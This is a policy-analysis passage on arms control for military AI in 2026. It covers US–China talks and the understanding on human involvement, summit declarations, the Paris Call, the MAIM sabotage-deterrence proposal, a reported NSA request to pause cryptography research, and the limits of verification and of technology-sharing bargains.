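Talks between the United States and China became more frequent in 2026. After Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May, both governments spoke of "strategic stability". But Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared their statements and found that the two governments meant different things by the term. In September their negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

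Xi's visit to Washington later that month produced more specific results. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes closely matching announcements from both governments. The two states set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's announcement that the dialogue had begun.

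Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This covers much more than nuclear weapons, but it rests on Bessent's account. Neither side has explained how the understanding will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

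Taken literally, the understanding would change very little. A commander who orders a swarm of drones into a strait is a human involved in launching an operation, even if the drones then choose every target. Bessent also said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" an AI makes. That standard is much stricter and would rule out some air defences that both countries probably want. People were involved at every stage of the false report about the Chinese ship, from the analyst to the boarding party.

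The incident channel may be more useful, because it could have helped if the boarding had gone ahead. But it works only if the other side answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. Soviet leaders used the hotline in 1967 because they already wanted to avoid a wider war.

### Declarations with more signatures

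Governments have also discussed military AI at a series of summits. About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call for responsible use in The Hague in February 2023. A similar number endorsed a more detailed text in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. In February 2026 only 35 of the 85 states at the summit in A Coruña, Spain, signed its declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said at the summit that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, since they wanted limits but feared restricting themselves while their adversaries remained unrestricted.

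States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014. The expert group that leads the talks works by consensus, so a single government can block a result. Its mandate gave it until the end of 2026 to settle the elements of a possible agreement. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further consultations, with Russia among the three. According to Peter Quaranto's 2026 essay for the Kroc Institute, more than 120 countries support a treaty, while a small group of powerful states, including the United States, considers one premature or unnecessary.

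A treaty that the main military powers haven't joined could still influence them, but states may abandon it when they feel threatened. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Russia had never joined, and its neighbours no longer wanted to give up a weapon that Russia could use against them.

The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 deals with frontier models in general. Developers who sign it promise to be able to shut down the models they control, including during training, and to support independent testing "where appropriate". Governments and companies promise to share warnings about serious incidents. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*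 (2026) listed nine of each, with Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone added and the Japanese company Sakana AI no longer included.

The later version also adds "verification" to the areas that need urgent results, but does not specify who would verify what. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and that the text sets no common limits on risk. The Call also never mentions armed forces. A shutdown switch in a commercial model might carry over to the version a military buys, but the Call does not oblige any army to keep it.

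| Date | Measure | Who accepted it | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Human control of nuclear use | United States and China | Political promise |
| February 2026 | Declaration on military AI, A Coruña | 35 states, without the United States or China | Political promise |
| September 2026 | AI dialogue and incident channel | United States and China | Political promise |
| November 2026 | Paris Call | Nine states and nine companies on the Dutch list | Political promise |
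| November 2026 | Human involvement in major military operations | United States and China, by Bessent's account | Oral account of an understanding |

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Some strategists think fear would restrain states better than promises. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published a proposal with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. It is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, if one state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. Because every state expects this, none should try. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* treats MAIM as a form of arms control, although it requires no signed agreement.

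A state's intelligence agencies first watch a rival's data centres, chip purchases and researchers for signs that the rival is building an AI powerful enough to overwhelm everyone else. The state then lets its rival know that it would disable such a project. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this threat is believable because a state would rather take the risks of attacking than live under a rival's permanent control or see that rival lose control of its AI.

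If the rival carries on anyway, the other state might first use spies or bribed employees to spoil the training data, or hackers to quietly degrade the training so that the finished model performs poorly. The next step is an open cyberattack on the cooling system or a nearby power station, and the last is to bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

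MAIM makes a policy of Katzke and Futerman's warning that a state far ahead in a race to superintelligence would invite an attack.

Whether the threat of sabotage deters a state depends heavily on what its rival can see. Suppose a successful bid for dominance in AI is worth 100 to a state, ordinary competition is worth 50, and a sabotaged bid would lose it 40. If the rival notices 60 per cent of bids in time and can stop half of those, it stops 30 per cent. A bid is then worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 40 = 58, which is more than 50, so the state goes ahead. If the rival notices 90 per cent and stops 80 per cent of those, a bid is worth −0.8 and the state holds back.

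Critics doubt that detection will be nearly that good, because a software breakthrough needs no new building. Hendrycks and a colleague, Adam Khoja, replied in 2025 that states have other ways to find out, including spies and hackers inside AI companies. A state also can't be sure that it has kept its project secret, and that doubt may deter it. The reply is reasonable for a project with thousands of staff and a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city, but weaker for a secret improvement that runs on existing computers.

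Another objection is that nobody knows what should count as a bid for dominance. Under nuclear deterrence a state retaliates against an unmistakable act, but under MAIM it must attack before the event, based on its judgement of a rival's intentions. Suppose one in 20 large AI projects is a real bid, and intelligence agencies identify 90 per cent of bids but wrongly flag 10 per cent of ordinary projects. Among 100 projects they would flag 4.5 real bids and 9.5 ordinary projects, so if a state attacked every flagged project, about two in three attacks would hit ordinary ones.

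Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states can agree on a line, and they suggest drawing it at AI systems that do AI research with little human help. A line need not be perfectly sharp to discourage a state from approaching it. But Rendall and colleagues point out that AI coding tools already play a crucial part in AI engineering, so companies are moving gradually towards that line and may cross it without making any single decision that a rival could recognise.

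The most serious objection is that sabotage could escalate the conflict. A state whose power station has just failed may retaliate before learning that its rival meant only to stop a computer program. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, discusses a different problem with secret sabotage. If the victim can't tell who attacked it, it can't threaten to punish the attacker, so sabotage becomes tempting even against ordinary projects. And if the victim blames a programming error, it won't learn to stop the project that provoked the attack.

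Supporters reply that escalating in small steps gives both sides time to stop, and that the alternatives are worse. History gives some reason to doubt that states would take those steps. The United States and the Soviet Union both feared a nuclear-armed China, but chose to accept one rather than attack. In September 1964 President Johnson's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, sounded out the Soviet ambassador about joint action against China's nuclear programme. The ambassador showed no interest, and China tested its first bomb three weeks later. In 1969 a Soviet diplomat asked how Washington would react to a Soviet attack on Chinese nuclear sites, but no attack followed.

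States have attacked weaker opponents, with mixed results. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded its nuclear work in secret. Mueller lists hiding and hardening AI facilities among the ways to avert an attack, and any government that took MAIM seriously would probably do both. This would make the facilities harder to detect or sabotage, which would weaken the deterrent.

MAIM therefore looks like an unreliable way to prevent a desperate race, though it might describe what would happen in one. It also applies only to a race for dominance, not to most military AI.

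### The request to pause code-breaking research

In late 2026 American officials reportedly tried to slow some AI research in their own country. *The New York Times* reported on 3 December that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause research on breaking codes, and to limit further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). The companies had found that their unreleased models were progressing unexpectedly fast on the mathematics behind encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) adds that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work, and that it was unclear whether every company had paused.

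The NSA disputed the reports on 8 December (Barrett 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). A joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI on 5 December did not mention a pause (Anthropic 2026). The companies said that they had restricted access to their findings and tightened security, and that they would not publish their methods. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not keep adversaries from making the same discoveries.

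If the reports are right, competition made a government more cautious in this case, because a discovery that a rival can steal is dangerous to its owner. Other people get some of the benefit too, since banks and hospitals worldwide use the same codes and are safer if nobody knows how to break them.

But the National Security Agency both protects American communications and reads foreign ones. Confining the research to a team that works with the agency would serve both purposes, because it would keep the method from thieves and might give the agency the first chance to use it. The agency kept its hacking tool EternalBlue secret for much the same reasons, and someone later stole it.

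The public warning on 2 December helped other countries more than a pause would have. The agency told organisations to move at once to post-quantum cryptography, codes designed to withstand quantum computers. Those codes rest on different mathematics and do not have the newly found weaknesses. Their designs are public, so a Chinese bank can adopt them as easily as an American one. The agency issued this warning before a theft, whereas with EternalBlue it waited until after one.

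China appears to have promised nothing in return. The request was one state's decision about its own secrets, and that state would probably drop it if it had convincing evidence that China was about to make the same discovery.

### What inspectors can count

Cold War inspectors had physical objects to examine. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. The two carried different warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from each missile, without opening it. The later New START treaty let the United States and Russia each inspect the other's nuclear forces up to 18 times a year. It expired in February 2026, and no inspections had taken place since 2020.

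No instrument can distinguish a drone that waits for human approval from one that does not, because the two may have the same body, camera and chip and differ only in a few lines of code. If inspectors read the code, they might find weaknesses that their own army could exploit, and the owner could install a different version after they approved it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* adds that researchers cannot yet look inside a neural network and produce evidence of danger that all experts would accept. AI also changes so quickly that a treaty might be out of date by the time negotiators finish it.

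The largest AI projects are easier to observe than smaller ones. They need huge numbers of specialised chips, which come from very few factories, and data centres that show up on satellite images. Inspectors could count the chips and measure electricity use to work out how much computing power a state had. But they could not tell from this whether it was training a medical model or a planner for air strikes, and they would miss the small models that steer drones.

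Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, say AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control because military and civilian systems are so similar and closely connected that proper monitoring would expose a state's military and commercial secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel and make military AI recognisable, for example through special hardware or digital watermarks. Companies that complied would gain access to government contracts and valuable markets. The incentive for companies is plausible, but armies are harder to persuade, because a mark that lets an inspector recognise a military system may also help an enemy find it.

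### Trading technology for restraint

A rival may keep its word even without perfect inspection, if it would lose something it values by cheating. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the leader in a technology race shares some of its discoveries, and the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous kind. The paper's precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons gave up the right to acquire them and received help with civilian nuclear power.

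Payment alone would not persuade the laggard to stay out of the race, because the leader could stop paying once it was too far ahead to be caught. The laggard knows this and refuses the deal. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again if the leader breaks its promise, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep it.

When winning would bring great rewards, the bargain works only if the gap between the rivals is moderate. A laggard very close behind would rather race, and a leader very far ahead doesn't need to make an offer. Stafford and Trager find that the bargain can survive even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly. They count about 40 countries that could build nuclear weapons and only nine that have. Alliances also explain this restraint, however, and critics argue that civilian nuclear assistance has sometimes spread weapons technology.

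American policy towards China currently favours competition over cooperation. Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres. Bessent called American technological leadership the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The controls make military sense, but they leave Washington with less to offer in exchange for Chinese restraint.

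### When restraint has held

The 1963 test ban shows how much an agreement depends on what each side can check. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance. They left out underground tests because it was harder to tell a small explosion from an earthquake without visiting the site. The United States had wanted at least seven inspections a year, but the Soviet Union had offered only two or three. Both sides then moved their tests underground and continued the arms race.

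The biological weapons treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme after joining it. The hotline agreement had no inspections either, but neither side had anything to gain by breaking it. States have therefore been fairly reliable in keeping promises that they had little reason to break, and promises whose violation a rival would notice soon enough to respond. They probably have little reason to break a promise to keep people in control of nuclear launches, at least if they are confident their forces would survive an attack.

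A ban on autonomous weapons currently meets neither condition. The weapons may offer a large military advantage, and a violation could go undetected until they were used in a war.

States can avoid part of this problem by regulating what a machine does instead of how its software works. In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the one that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 for incidents at sea. It could require an unmanned ship to keep its distance from another country's vessels, signal its turns and never simulate an attack. American and Chinese captains could see whether each other's drone boats obeyed these rules without either navy sharing its code.
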